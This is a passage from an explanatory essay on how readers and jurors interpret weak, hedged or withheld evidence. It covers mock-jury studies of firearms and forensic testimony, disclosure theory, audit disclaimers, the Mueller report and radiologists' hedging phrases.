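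Fernbach told Good Morning America that people focus too much on the weak item and are less likely to bring other facts into the decision, an explanation that doesn't involve the speaker's motives. A person asked about electric cars without any prompt might think of petrol prices and better batteries, but one who has read about the tax credit thinks about the credit and finds it small. All five experiments called for quick, intuitive judgements, which probably made the other facts easier to overlook.

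This explanation and the one about faint praise have different implications for a hedged finding. A patient who reasons that his doctor would have told him about a tumour is drawing a conclusion about the doctor, and he may be right. A patient with a strong family history of cancer who reads about one faint shadow and judges his risk by the shadow alone has forgotten something he already knew, so his relief is a mistake even if the doctor is perfectly reliable. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) point out in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* that the two mechanisms don't exclude each other, so both could affect the same reader.

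### Weak support for guilt in a mock trial

In court, forensic scientists sometimes translate a likelihood ratio into words. *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015) describes a scale that a British association of forensic providers recommends. On this scale, a ratio between 1 and 10 is "weak or limited" support, one between 100 and 1,000 is "moderately strong", and one above a million is "extremely strong". Even "weak or limited" support for the prosecution's account is evidence of guilt, because the ratio is above 1.

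Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, tested whether lay people take it that way. They recruited undergraduates and online workers for two experiments about a larceny trial. In the first, 494 participants read incriminating expert testimony of low, moderate or high strength. According to Perkins, in *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, the three likelihood ratios were 4.5, 450 and 495,000, and each participant saw either the number or the matching phrase. In the weakest numerical version, the expert said the evidence was 4.5 times more likely if the suspect's shoe had made the mark than if it had not.

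Participants who read the number 4.5 thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty than before. Those who read "weak or limited" thought guilt less likely than before, although the evidence supported guilt. Participants reacted about equally to ratios of 450 and 495,000, although the second is more than a thousand times stronger. Whichever format they saw, they changed their minds much less than they should have under Bayes' theorem.

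In the second experiment, 411 participants read either incriminating evidence or evidence that favoured the defendant. They treated weak evidence as pointing the opposite way only when it was incriminating. Martire and colleagues took this to support the explanation that jurors expect a prosecutor to bring strong evidence and so count weak evidence against her. Jurors may expect less of the defence, which only has to raise a doubt.

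A later study by Martire's group (2014) compared four ways of expressing weak support. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of participants who took the evidence to point the opposite way in each.

| How the expert expressed weak support | Participants who inverted it |
|---|---|
| The phrase "weak or limited" | 64% |
| A cross just past the midpoint of a line | 38% |
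| The phrase, with the whole scale of phrases and ratios | 32% |
| The likelihood ratio as a number | 13% |

These figures count against the idea that jurors were mostly thinking about stronger evidence that the prosecution had failed to produce. The full scale shows several stronger grades that the expert could have chosen. If the lack of stronger evidence had been driving the effect, the scale should have made more people invert the evidence, but the share fell by half. A simpler explanation for many of the inversions is that people took "weak support" as a criticism of the case, like "a weak argument", and that the scale corrected this by showing that the phrase favoured the prosecution.

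A juror who did reason about missing evidence would have to distinguish gaps in the shoe mark from gaps in the prosecutor's case. The likelihood ratio already accounts for everything the expert saw and failed to see in the mark. If a juror lowers it because a better match would have produced a higher number, he counts the same shortcoming twice. He could reasonably wonder why the prosecutor had nothing better than a weak shoe mark, but that is a judgement about the prosecutor's case.

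Morrison and colleagues criticize Martire's group for asking participants about guilt when the likelihood ratio concerned only the source of the mark. A person could accept that the defendant's shoe probably made the mark and still doubt that he committed the theft. That would explain why beliefs moved too little, but not why they moved backwards or why they did so mostly for the verbal phrase. Thompson and Newman suspected that the small shifts came partly from asking people to state odds and partly from a low opinion of shoeprint evidence. Their own experiment, with 541 people, used no likelihood ratio below 100, so it does not show how people treat weak support.

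### Withheld results

The teacher, the surveyor and the forensic expert all said something, but sometimes a party that has a result says nothing about it. Economists have a theory of what a reader should conclude from that silence. It goes back to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom, and a VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure cites both.

Suppose inspectors give restaurants hygiene scores from 1 to 5, with equal numbers of restaurants at each score, and each restaurant decides whether to post its score in the window. Diners at first assume that a restaurant with no posted score is average, a 3. Restaurants with a 4 or 5 gain by posting their scores, so they do. The rest have scores of 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. Once diners realise this, the restaurants with a 3 gain by posting too. The remaining 1s and 2s average 1.5, so the 2s post as well. Only restaurants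 with a 1 still have no reason to post, so a diner who sees no score should assume it is a 1.

The argument holds only if diners know that the restaurant has a score, posting it costs nothing, and nobody can post a false one. Diners must also follow the reasoning to its end. If they keep assuming that an empty window means a 3, restaurants with a 1 or a 2 benefit from not posting their scores.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. The amount senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate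 on average. They therefore withheld bad news in the correct belief that some receivers would not assume the worst.

The receivers may have treated silence as a mildly bad sign, rather than as good news, and still have been too trusting, because under the theory they should have assumed the worst. Readers outside the laboratory are probably even more trusting, because they seldom find out later what a company left out and so get little feedback to learn from. VoxEU recommends that policymakers help customers understand what silence means.

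This pessimism is justified only if the silent party has a result to hide. A manufacturer that never tested its product for a hazard has nothing to withhold, and its silence is like the lack of gunshot residue evidence against a suspect whose hands the police never tested. A customer usually can't tell whether a silent manufacturer is hiding a result or never ran the test. A hedge can be similarly hard to interpret, because a firm with a worrying result might prefer to call it inconclusive.

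### Auditors' disclaimers of opinion

An auditor disclaims an opinion on a set of accounts when she lacks the evidence to form one. An investor who wants reassurance might assume that she could have given an adverse opinion but chose not to, and conclude that the accounts are acceptable. But she lacked the evidence for an adverse opinion too, so its absence doesn't show that the accounts are sound.

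A reader usually learns more from the absence of a clean audit opinion. Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies have seriously misleading accounts, and auditors disclaim an opinion on 20 of those 50 and on 19 of the 950 sound companies, whose records are usually good enough to check. A disclaimer is then 20 times as likely for a company with misleading accounts as for a sound one, and it raises the chance that the accounts are misleading from 5 per cent to 51 per cent.

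However, a disclaimer is not evidence of misleading accounts if auditors issue it for reasons unconnected with the accounts, as when the auditors of English councils ran out of time. If they had run out of time on 40 per cent of councils with sound accounts and 40 per cent of those with misleading ones, the ratio would be 1, and the chance that a council's accounts were misleading would stay at 5 per cent after a disclaimer. A resident would therefore be wrong to take such a disclaimer as a sign of scandal.

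### The Mueller report

In March 2019 the special counsel Robert Mueller completed his investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 American presidential election. He had also examined whether President Trump obstructed justice, but reached no verdict. He wrote that his report did not conclude that the president had committed a crime, but did not exonerate him either. Attorney General William Barr sent Congress a letter that quoted this sentence and added his own conclusion that the evidence was not sufficient to establish obstruction. The president announced that the report had completely exonerated him.

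Mueller had decided in advance not to say that the president had committed a crime. He accepted the Justice Department's position that prosecutors cannot indict a sitting president, and he thought it unfair to accuse a man who would have no trial in which to clear his name. A person who reads Mueller's sentence as an all-clear might argue that a prosecutor who finds a crime after almost two years of investigation will charge the suspect with it. That inference is sound in an ordinary case, where the prosecutor can accuse the suspect and has every reason to, but not in Mueller's.

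Mueller could still clear the president. He wrote that if he had been confident that the president clearly did not obstruct justice, he would have said so. This made him an extreme version of the second surveyor, able to clear but never to condemn. He was practically certain to hedge if the president had committed the crime, but might have either hedged or cleared him if he had not. The hedge could therefore justify raising a reader's suspicion or leaving it unchanged, but not lowering it. How much it should have raised suspicion depends on how often an innocent president would fail to meet Mueller's demanding standard of "clearly".

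The public also had to distinguish Mueller's finding on conspiracy from his finding on obstruction. Mueller wrote that the investigation did not establish that the Trump campaign had conspired with the Russian government. That was a null result from a long search, and it favoured the president to some extent. Anyone who heard a single summary of the whole report could easily have applied that result to obstruction as well.

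### Which inference wins

When a speaker has a stake in the conclusion, a reasonable reader treats a weak or missing statement as evidence against what the speaker wanted to show. The teacher wants James to get a place, so feeble praise counts against James. The restaurant wants customers, so an empty window counts against the food. By the same reasoning, "we cannot rule out danger" should reassure people when it comes from a campaigner against phone masts, who would have announced a proven danger if she had one, but alarm them when it comes from the company that builds the masts, which would have preferred to announce that they were safe. When the speaker has no stake, as one hopes is true of a surveyor or a radiologist, the reader has to rely on knowing which firmer statements the expert usually makes.

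Whether a statement looks strong or weak depends on what the reader already expected. Harris and colleagues describe experiments from 2002 in which McKenzie, Lee and Chen had people judge legal and personal disputes. Evidence helped a side only if it reached a minimum strength, and that minimum was higher when the other side had already made a strong case. Likewise, the same report of "cannot rule out" may reassure a patient who arrived convinced that he had cancer and worry one who came for a routine check.

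Barnett and colleagues tested the role of expectations most directly, with a game they call the Stick Contest. A judge has to decide whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, average more or less than five inches. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each may show the judge one. One contestant wins if the judge decides the average is more than five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is less.

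Suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" shows the judge a six-inch stick, and all lengths are equally common. If he picked the stick at random, the other four should average five inches. The expected average of all five is then 5.2 inches, which supports "longer". But if he picked his longest stick, the other four lie between one and six inches and should average 3.5. The expected average of all five is then four inches, which supports "shorter".

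The 723 participants first played the contestants, saying which of five example sticks each would show, and then acted as judge. Two thirds (485) had expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When people in this group saw a stick only one inch past the midpoint in the contestant's favour, their average belief in his claim was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, so the stick had backfired. Among the other third, the average was 50.1, so the stick had made almost no difference.

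The result fits the idea that weak evidence backfires when people expect a speaker to present his strongest evidence. It is weaker evidence that this expectation causes the backfire, because Barnett and colleagues measured participants' expectations without trying to change them. People who pay closer attention may be more likely both to expect the strongest stick and to see what a weak one implies. All participants also played the role of contestant before that of judge, which may have prompted them to think about the contestant's choice. A statistical model that included each person's expectations fitted the data best, but its lead over the best model without them was small compared with the margins of error.

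Some participants who expected a weaker stick may have thought that a contestant would avoid his best stick to seem fair. Similarly, a patient who believes that radiologists always understate what they see will take little comfort from a mild report.

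## Inconclusive and "cannot exclude" conclusions before mock jurors

Firearms examiners sometimes tell a jury less than they believe because a judge has ordered them to. For decades they testified that a bullet or cartridge case had come from one particular gun and no other in the world. After scientific reviews questioned whether examiners had been shown to do this reliably, some judges limited their testimony. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024) describes a case in which the judge let the expert say at most that the recovered gun "cannot be excluded" as the source of a cartridge case. Jurors who hear this phrase don't know whether the examiner found a match but wasn't allowed to say so, or couldn't tell either way.

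Other courts set milder limits. Stetson University's *Words Count*, a note for people who teach trial advocacy, lists several. One judge let the expert explain how the cartridge cases resembled each other, but not conclude that they came from a specific pistol and no other. Another allowed a conclusion only "to a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty". In 2011, the highest court in Massachusetts advised against phrases such as "absolute certainty". These limits protect a defendant only if jurors give weaker wording less weight.

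### "Cannot be excluded" and "inconclusive"

*Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, 2020) tested this in two experiments with online participants, about 200 for each version of the case. In the first experiment, 1,420 people read a summary of a criminal case in which a firearms examiner gave one of seven conclusions, and decided whether to convict. According to a summary by CSAFE, the researchers' forensic statistics centre, a "match" tripled the rate of guilty verdicts compared with an inconclusive result. Softer descriptions of a match, including the one about ballistic certainty, had much the same effect as the word "match". Only "cannot be excluded" had a smaller effect, doubling the rate.

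In the second experiment, 1,260 people read the same case with one of three conclusions: a match, "cannot be excluded" or "inconclusive". Some also read a cross-examination of the examiner. Again, both a match and "cannot be excluded" led to significantly more guilty verdicts than "inconclusive", and the cross-examination did not consistently reduce them. Calling a defence expert may work better. In a later experiment, *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony*, most participants convicted when nobody rebutted the examiner, but significantly fewer did when the defence called an expert.

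Whether "cannot be excluded" helped the defendant therefore depends on which conclusion it is compared with. It led to fewer convictions than a match, and participants thought it less likely that the defendant's gun had fired the bullet. But it led to about twice as many convictions as "inconclusive", although an examiner who reports an inconclusive result hasn't excluded the gun either. This may be because "cannot be excluded" keeps participants thinking about the defendant's gun, while "inconclusive" describes only the comparison, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

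### How much of the doubling the evidence could justify

The effect of a finding on convictions depends on how close jurors already were to convicting, so twice as many convictions does not mean that jurors found the evidence twice as strong. Suppose 100 jurors will convict only if they are at least 90 per cent sure of guilt. Before the examiner testifies, ten are 92 per cent sure, ten are 85 per cent sure, and the rest are at most 50 per cent sure. A result with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the jurors at 85 per cent to 92 per cent, and convictions double from ten to twenty. If the jurors at 85 per cent had started at 60 per cent, the same result would have raised them only to 75 per cent and changed no verdicts.

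The size of the increase is therefore hard to judge, but its direction is easier to check, because researchers have counted what examiners report in tests where the correct answer is known. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) had 228 examiners from American crime laboratories make 1,811 comparisons of cartridge cases fired by two models of pistol, the Beretta 92FS and the HiPoint C9. The table combines the counts for both models, and the ratios are calculated from those counts.

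| What the examiner reported | Same gun (911 pairs) | Different guns (900 pairs) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 851 | 5 | about 170 |
| Inconclusive, some agreement of marks | 38 | 27 | 1.4 |
| Inconclusive, neither agreement nor disagreement | 19 | 86 | about 1/5 |
| Inconclusive, some disagreement | 1 | 201 | about 1/200 |
| Inconclusive, no further detail | 1 | 9 | about 1/9 |
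| Elimination | 1 | 572 | about 1/580 |

Several of these ratios depend on a single pair of cartridge cases, so they are very rough. Even so, the strength of "cannot be excluded" as evidence clearly depends on which result the examiner reached. If a judge has made her use the phrase in place of an identification, the ratio is about 170, and jurors would be right to convict far more often than after an inconclusive result. If she uses it for anything short of an elimination, it covers 910 of the 911 same-gun pairs and 328 of the 900 different-gun pairs, a ratio of 2.7. That is weak evidence of guilt, while an inconclusive result of any grade has a ratio of 0.18 and is evidence of innocence, so some increase in convictions would be reasonable here too.

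If the examiner uses "cannot be excluded" as another way to report an inconclusive result, the increase is unjustified. The evidence would be the same with either wording, and on average it would favour the defendant. A juror who hears only the phrase has to guess which of these practices the examiner follows.

A juror who guesses that the examiner privately found a match still has to decide how far to trust her. The ratio of 170 depends on only five false identifications, and Guyll and colleagues put its plausible range at 71 to over 1,000. Some critics reject such figures altogether. The statistician Maria Cuellar and her co-workers, in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024), reviewed studies that test examiners on samples of known origin and found flaws "so grave that they render the studies invalid", as quoted in Undark's *Rifling Through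 the Evidence*. On their view, nobody knows how often examiners are wrong. A judge who shares this view might limit an examiner to "cannot be excluded" to stop jurors from relying on her identification, but that would fail if jurors guessed the identification from the phrase and relied on it anyway.

### "Consistent with" and an Illinois ruling

Some courts have tried a different compromise, letting the examiner say that the marks on a bullet are "consistent with" the defendant's gun. Taken literally, this is a modest claim, because marks can be consistent with many guns. *Ineffectiveness of the “Consistent with” Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Identification Testimony* (Garrett, Scurich and Faigman, 2025) tested how mock jurors interpret this wording. Participants read a case file and decided whether the prosecution had proved beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant fired a gun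 in a public place.

| Examiner's wording | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|
| Identified the defendant's gun | 47.3% |
| Marks "consistent with" the defendant's gun | 47.6% |
| "Cannot exclude" the defendant's gun | 32.7% |

"Consistent with" thus gave the defendant no protection, while "cannot exclude" reduced convictions by just under a third. When AFTE, the firearms examiners' association, responded to the Maryland ruling in *Abruquah v. State*, it cited a study of doctors' testimony that found people interpret "consistent with" differently and advised caution in using it in court.

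A judge in Cook County, Illinois, set out these percentages in *State v. Kimberley* on 1 July 2025, before the study appeared in print. He barred the prosecution's examiner from giving an opinion identifying the gun. Stetson University attributes the ruling partly to the experiment and partly to his concerns that examiners rely on subjective judgement and have no established error rate. He still let the prosecution show that the cartridge cases were all .40 calibre, if it laid the necessary foundation.

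The experiment supports part of this reasoning. A judge who distrusts identifications cannot solve the problem by substituting "consistent with". But "cannot exclude" did reduce convictions, so the experiment does not by itself show that a judge has to keep the opinion out completely. None of the three groups heard only about the calibre, as the jury in *Kimberley* would, so we cannot tell how many of the 32.7 per cent who convicted after "cannot exclude" would have convicted on the rest of the file alone.

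Other Illinois judges have been less sceptical of firearms examiners. In *People v. Wells* (2026), an appellate panel held that a defence lawyer had not failed his client by not challenging their testimony, because its general acceptance was "not unsettled". The order is binding precedent only in limited circumstances.

### "Inconclusive" treated as no evidence

*Do inconclusive forensic decisions disadvantage the innocent?* (Madon, Burd and Guyll, 2024) reports two experiments on how jurors interpret "inconclusive" itself. In the first, 492 participants learned that a forensic expert had found a match, found no match or reached an inconclusive result. In the second, 1,002 participants each received one of five versions of a case. Three versions had the same results as before, in the fourth the expert called the evidence unsuitable for analysis, and the fifth had no forensic evidence or expert.

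The second experiment is especially useful because it includes a version without an expert. If participants took "inconclusive" as an alarm, they should have judged the suspect more harshly than people who heard no expert. If they took it as an all-clear, they should have judged the suspect more leniently.

Madon and colleagues measured the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual answers vary.

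| Comparison with the inconclusive result | Average difference | More incriminating |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 0.96 | Match |
| No match | 0.62 | Inconclusive |
| Unsuitable for analysis | 0.12 | About equal |
| No forensic evidence | 0.07 | About equal |

Participants therefore read the inconclusive result as neutral. They judged the suspect much as if nobody had examined the evidence, and more harshly than if the expert had cleared him. The inconclusive result did not backfire on the prosecution, unlike the "weak or limited" shoeprint evidence in the experiments by Martire's group.

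"About equal" needs some caution, because the experiment could easily have missed a small tendency to read an inconclusive result as an all-clear or an alarm. If the 1,002 participants were divided evenly, each group had about 200 people, which gives only an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. But if jurors had understood an inconclusive result as evidence of innocence, their judgements should have been much closer to those after a non-match, and they weren't.

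The study's online supplement contains first-experiment participants' explanations of what the firearms expert had meant. Two coders who did not know which version each person had read judged whether each answer treated the evidence as uninformative. They found that 113 answers from the inconclusive group did, compared with two from the match group and three from the no-match group. The sample sizes reported for the supplement's statistical tests imply that 159 people in the inconclusive group answered, so the 113 make up about 71 per cent.

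These answers are weaker evidence of a neutral reading than the judgements about the suspect. The coders counted answers such as "They were not able to tell if the casings were from his gun", which accurately paraphrases an inconclusive result. A participant could write that and still conclude that the gun was probably the wrong one, because the question was about the expert's meaning, not the participant's own inference. The remaining 29 per cent did not all read the result as an alarm or an all-clear, because their category included every other kind of answer, even from people who had not understood the testimony.

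### Why a neutral reading can hurt an innocent defendant

Treating an inconclusive result as neutral discards information that usually favours the defendant. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, examiners called 6.5 per cent of same-gun pairs inconclusive, and 35.9 per cent of different-gun pairs. At these rates, if 1,000 suspects had guns of the right kind that did not fire the cartridge, examiners would clear about 635, wrongly identify the guns of about six, and report an inconclusive result for about 359. A juror who starts from even odds and hears an inconclusive result should put the chance that the suspect's gun fired the cartridge at about 15 per cent. A juror who treats the result as neutral leaves it at 50 per cent. A suspect who would have gone free after a clear elimination may then be convicted on the rest of the evidence.

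Criminal Legal News reported Guyll as saying that nobody would want to be "an innocent guy sitting in a courtroom" when the result came back inconclusive. He and his colleagues recommend that prosecutors disclose inconclusive results to the defence, and that defence lawyers consider them as possible grounds for reopening a conviction.

How much an inconclusive result should help a defendant depends on the gun. Berettas leave fewer marks than HiPoints, which makes their cartridge cases harder to compare. If the odds were even beforehand, an inconclusive result left a 24 per cent chance that a given Beretta had fired the cartridge, but less than a 2 per cent chance for a HiPoint. Some examiners often answered "inconclusive" for cartridge cases fired by different guns, while others seldom or never did, so the same answer from two examiners can deserve different weight.

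One explanation for the pattern is that examiners hold back eliminations they could have made. Smith and Wells, of Iowa State University, reanalysed the same 1,811 comparisons with a mathematical model. Cramer reports in a Futurity news story that examiners called 32 per cent of mismatches inconclusive but only 1 per cent of matches. Smith argued that examiners "almost certainly knew" that most of their inconclusive cases were mismatches. The headline of the university's release, in Lab Manager, says that such reports conceal evidence of innocence.

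Those percentages match the ones for the HiPoint pistols in the original study. With the Berettas, examiners called 12 per cent of matches and 40 per cent of mismatches inconclusive. Some of those inconclusive results probably reflect genuine difficulty, since examiners have less reason to withhold an identification they are confident of. The charge of concealment is therefore more convincing for guns that mark well than for guns that mark poorly.

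As in the invented gun case, an inconclusive result can also be neutral or mildly incriminating for a juror who did not already know that the suspect's gun matched the cartridge in calibre and other class characteristics. Nobody told participants this in Madon's version without an expert. By the rates in Guyll's study, the result is neutral for such a juror if about 18 per cent of the other guns that could have fired the cartridge also match it in these ways, and it counts slightly against the defendant if fewer do.

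### Blind tests in Houston

Examiners in most studies know they are being tested and may answer more cautiously than they would in casework. The Houston Forensic Science Center therefore began slipping mock cases in among real ones in 2015. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of 51 such cases. The examiners never identified the wrong gun or eliminated the right one, but they called 31 per cent of same-gun pairs and 74 per cent of different-gun pairs inconclusive. Results differed greatly between bullets and cartridge cases.

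| Evidence | Inconclusive, same gun | Inconclusive, different guns | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartridge cases | 10 of 194 (5%) | 47 of 71 (66%) | about 1/13 |
| Bullets | 109 of 192 (57%) | 59 of 72 (82%) | about 0.7 |

If there is a 50 per cent chance that the suspect's gun fired the cartridge cases, an inconclusive comparison should reduce it to about 7 per cent. For bullets, the chance falls only to about 41 per cent, so a juror who ignores the result makes only a small error. Other laboratories might get quite different figures, because this one deliberately included some poor specimens and guns that mark bullets badly, and one case could supply many comparisons.

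Examiners sometimes recognised the mock cases despite the blinding. The laboratory gave them a gift card for spotting a mock case and charged them a dollar for mistaking a real case for a mock one, and one examiner recognised a test gun because it smelled too old. Scurich worked with the laboratory's staff on a second paper, *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), which compared the mock cases examiners had spotted with those they had not. The Hawthorne effect is people's tendency to change their behaviour when they know they are being studied. According to Undark, examiners were 43.5 per cent more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they had recognised a test.

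Only three of the 11 examiners spotted any of the tests, whether with bullets or cartridge cases. They may have been more cautious than their colleagues, or the specimens that looked fake may have been harder to compare. Guyll told Undark that several problems prevent firm conclusions from these data, and the journal's editor said the journal had opened an investigation after people raised concerns about the paper. Peter Stout, the head of the laboratory, thinks something does change when examiners know they are being tested, but acknowledges that so few examiners may not represent the roughly 900 in the country.

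If the effect is real, a juror still can't tell which way to correct for it. If examiners under test give extra inconclusive answers to matches and mismatches alike, an inconclusive answer would be less informative in studies than in casework, and would favour real defendants more than the study figures suggest. If they give the extra answers mainly to mismatches, an inconclusive answer would favour real defendants less than the figures suggest.

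Scurich and his co-authors also pointed to a survey in which examiners called about 20 per cent of their casework inconclusive, compared with over 50 per cent in some studies. Guyll's volunteers knew they were in a study and had an overall rate of 21 per cent, so examiners who know they are being tested do not always give far more inconclusive answers. Volunteers may also differ from other examiners. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* says that its volunteers were not a random sample, but argues that nobody has evidence that volunteers perform better than their colleagues.

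### Negative tests for gunshot residue

Jurors also have trouble weighing negative test results. In the gunshot-residue experiments by Thompson and colleagues, 420 people from a jury pool accounted only crudely for the test's detection rate. Undergraduates in the earlier experiment seemed to give a negative result little or no weight when the test would detect half of all shooters.

The finding about undergraduates rests on only 115 people, split into three groups of fewer than 40, with detection rates of 0, 50 and 100 per cent. With groups that small, even a fall in guilty verdicts from 50 to 33 per cent would reach statistical significance only about one time in three. The students may have given the result some weight that the experiment was too small to detect.

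Thompson and colleagues also tried to influence how the students interpreted the negative result. Some students read expert testimony stressing that failing to find residue is a useful clue. Others read testimony stressing that it proves nothing, because a shooter can test negative. Prosecutors sometimes call experts to give the second kind of testimony because they worry that jurors expect every case to have the forensic evidence they see on television. Neither kind had a significant effect in this small experiment, and the detection rate mattered more.

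### "Not excluded, therefore included"

When a laboratory can draw no conclusion from a mixture of several people's DNA, perhaps because there was too little of it, a prosecutor can use the "inconclusive" fallacy described earlier to offer the jury an alarming reading of the result. Kulick and Perlin trace the error to a misuse of the law of the excluded middle, the rule of logic that a statement is either true or false.

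The rule does apply to the DNA itself, because either some of the defendant's DNA is in the mixture or none of it is. But the laboratory may not be able to tell which. It can answer "included", "excluded" or "inconclusive". Ruling out "excluded" leaves the other two, and in this case the laboratory has already reported "inconclusive". The same faulty reasoning would let the defence argue from the same report that the laboratory did not include the defendant, so he must be excluded and therefore innocent.

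The last step, from inclusion to guilt, has a gap too, because the defendant may have left his DNA there innocently.

The prosecutor's first step, describing an inconclusive DNA result as "not excluded", is literally accurate but could still make a guilty verdict more likely. In the firearms experiments by Garrett and colleagues, a very similar change of wording, from "inconclusive" to "cannot be excluded", came with about twice as many guilty verdicts. If jurors react to DNA in the same way, a prosecutor could gain from this step alone, without claiming that the defendant was included, and a judge who bars only the word "included" from the closing speech would leave most of the problem in place.

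### Limits of mock-jury experiments

Most of these mock jurors read a short summary alone and had nothing at stake, whereas real jurors hear witnesses over days, argue with one another and can send people to prison. CSAFE recommends that future firearms studies use video testimony and let participants discuss the case. *Intimate partner rape*, a study of verdicts in rape trials, cites some research in which participants blamed a victim less when they watched a trial than when they read about it. The study also warns against relying on students, who made up the whole sample in the first gunshot-residue experiment.

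Some online participants also pay little attention. When Madon's team asked people in the match group what the firearms expert had meant, one answered "Shotgun" and another "They found the kidnapper", although the case was about a shooting. Careless answers add noise to every group, which tends to make real differences look smaller. This matters most when a study finds no difference, such as between an inconclusive result and no forensic evidence.

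Other weaknesses probably distort the conviction rates more than the comparisons between wordings. All participants in an experiment read much the same case, so the artificiality of that case cannot easily explain why "cannot exclude" led to fewer convictions than "consistent with". But the effect of a phrase may depend on the strength of the other evidence. If that evidence is so strong that nearly everyone convicts, or so weak that nearly everyone acquits, the examiner's wording could change few verdicts.

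Deliberation could change the results in either direction. A juror who knows that inconclusive results usually favour the defendant might persuade the other eleven, but so might one who reasons like Kulick and Perlin's prosecutor. Jurors' votes may also differ from their beliefs. In *3D-printed models in the courtroom*, 13 participants deliberated in four small juries. Ten thought the defendant guilty, but four of those ten sat on juries that acquitted her, mostly because they found the evidence insufficient. A jury like that might acquit after an inconclusive result even if most of its members suspected the defendant. Reading the result as neutral would then harm an innocent defendant less than experiments on individuals suggest.

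## Hedged medical results and the people who receive them

Unlike mock jurors, patients read hedged findings about their own bodies, and some then choose a biopsy or an operation. They increasingly see the specialist's exact words, because hospitals give them access to reports that radiologists once wrote only for other doctors.

### Why doctors hedge

Radiologists hedge routinely. Callen, Dupont and colleagues (2020), in *Between Always and Never*, used software to search 642,569 reports from one American teaching hospital for words such as "likely", "could" and "suggestive", and found that 33.8 per cent of the reports contained at least one. Some of this hedging reflects what an image can show. More than half of the reports on chests and abdomens contained such a word, compared with 29.5 per cent of those by general radiologists.

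How often a radiologist hedges also depends on personal habit. Individual radiologists expressed doubt in 20 to 55 per cent of their reports, and neither their speciality nor their years of experience fully explained the difference. A patient therefore learns less from a hedge when the radiologist hedges often. However, the count covers every expression of doubt, including "likely", which is much firmer than "cannot exclude".

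Radiologists may also lack information about the patient. A shadow on a lung could be pneumonia or a tumour, and a radiologist who knew the patient had been feverish for three days would lean towards pneumonia. If she doesn't know, she may mention both and add "clinical correlation required" to ask the treating doctor to compare the image with the symptoms. *Radiology reporting*, an article on how radiologists write, quotes a spoof news story in which a "master radiologist" signs off with this phrase after raising every known disorder. The article concedes that almost all radiologists sometimes avoid committing themselves.

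Fear of blame may also encourage hedging. The Radiological Society of North America describes research suggesting that worries about malpractice claims could lead some radiologists to recommend more follow-up scans. That research concerned recommendations, but the same worry could affect wording, since a radiologist who wrote that she could not exclude cancer has some protection if cancer appears later. But Callen and colleagues note that doctors who fail to communicate uncertainty can harm patients and end up in court, so a hedge that protects the radiologist may also describe the scan honestly.

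### Probabilities for "cannot exclude"

Mityul, Gilcrease-Garcia and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretive Differences Between Patients and Radiologists Regarding the Diagnostic Confidence*, asked patients and radiologists how likely metastatic disease (cancer that has spread) would be if a report used each of ten phrases. According to AuntMinnie's *For the patient's sake, radiology reports must be clear* (2016), an account of an earlier conference talk, the researchers approached 138 patients who were waiting for scans, and 115 took part. They also emailed 133 radiologists, and 59 answered.

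According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Patients’ Interpretations of Radiology Reports* (2016), participants chose one of five probability ranges, which the researchers scored as 1 (0 to 25 per cent), 2 (26 to 50), 3 (51 to 75), 4 (76 to 99) or 5 (100 per cent). The table gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for each group's score, roughly the range in which the group's true average is likely to lie.

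| Phrase used of metastatic disease | Patients | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | 4.0–4.4 | 3.5–3.8 |
| "Represent" | 3.3–3.7 | 4.7–4.9 |
| "Diagnostic for" | 3.1–3.6 | 4.7–4.9 |
| "Compatible with" | 3.1–3.5 | 3.5–3.9 |
| "Likely represent" | 3.0–3.4 | 3.8–4.0 |
| "Concerning for" | 2.6–3.1 | 3.0–3.3 |
| "Consistent with" | 2.4–2.9 | 3.9–4.2 |
| "May represent" | 2.4–2.8 | 2.3–2.6 |
| "Suspicious for" | 2.3–2.8 | 3.1–3.4 |
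| "Cannot be excluded" | 2.0–2.5 | 1.6–1.9 |

AuntMinnie prints these intervals beside medians, but several of them do not contain the median. The intervals almost certainly describe averages, because the patients' averages in Diagnostic Imaging fall inside them.

Both groups ranked "cannot be excluded" lowest, but the patients do not seem to have read it as an all-clear. Their average score was 2.23, and a score of 2 already meant a 26 to 50 per cent chance of metastatic cancer, which few people would find reassuring. The median was 2, so at least half of the patients put the chance at 50 per cent or less, but at least nine must have put it above 50 per cent to bring the average above 2.

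Patients also rated "cannot be excluded" and "probably" significantly higher than radiologists did, and six of the other phrases significantly lower. The higher score for "cannot be excluded" may reflect uncertainty about what the phrase means rather than alarm. Patients who are unsure tend to scatter their answers, which pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. This raises the average for the weakest phrase and lowers it for the strongest ones. Radiologists agreed with one another more than patients did, as this explanation would predict.

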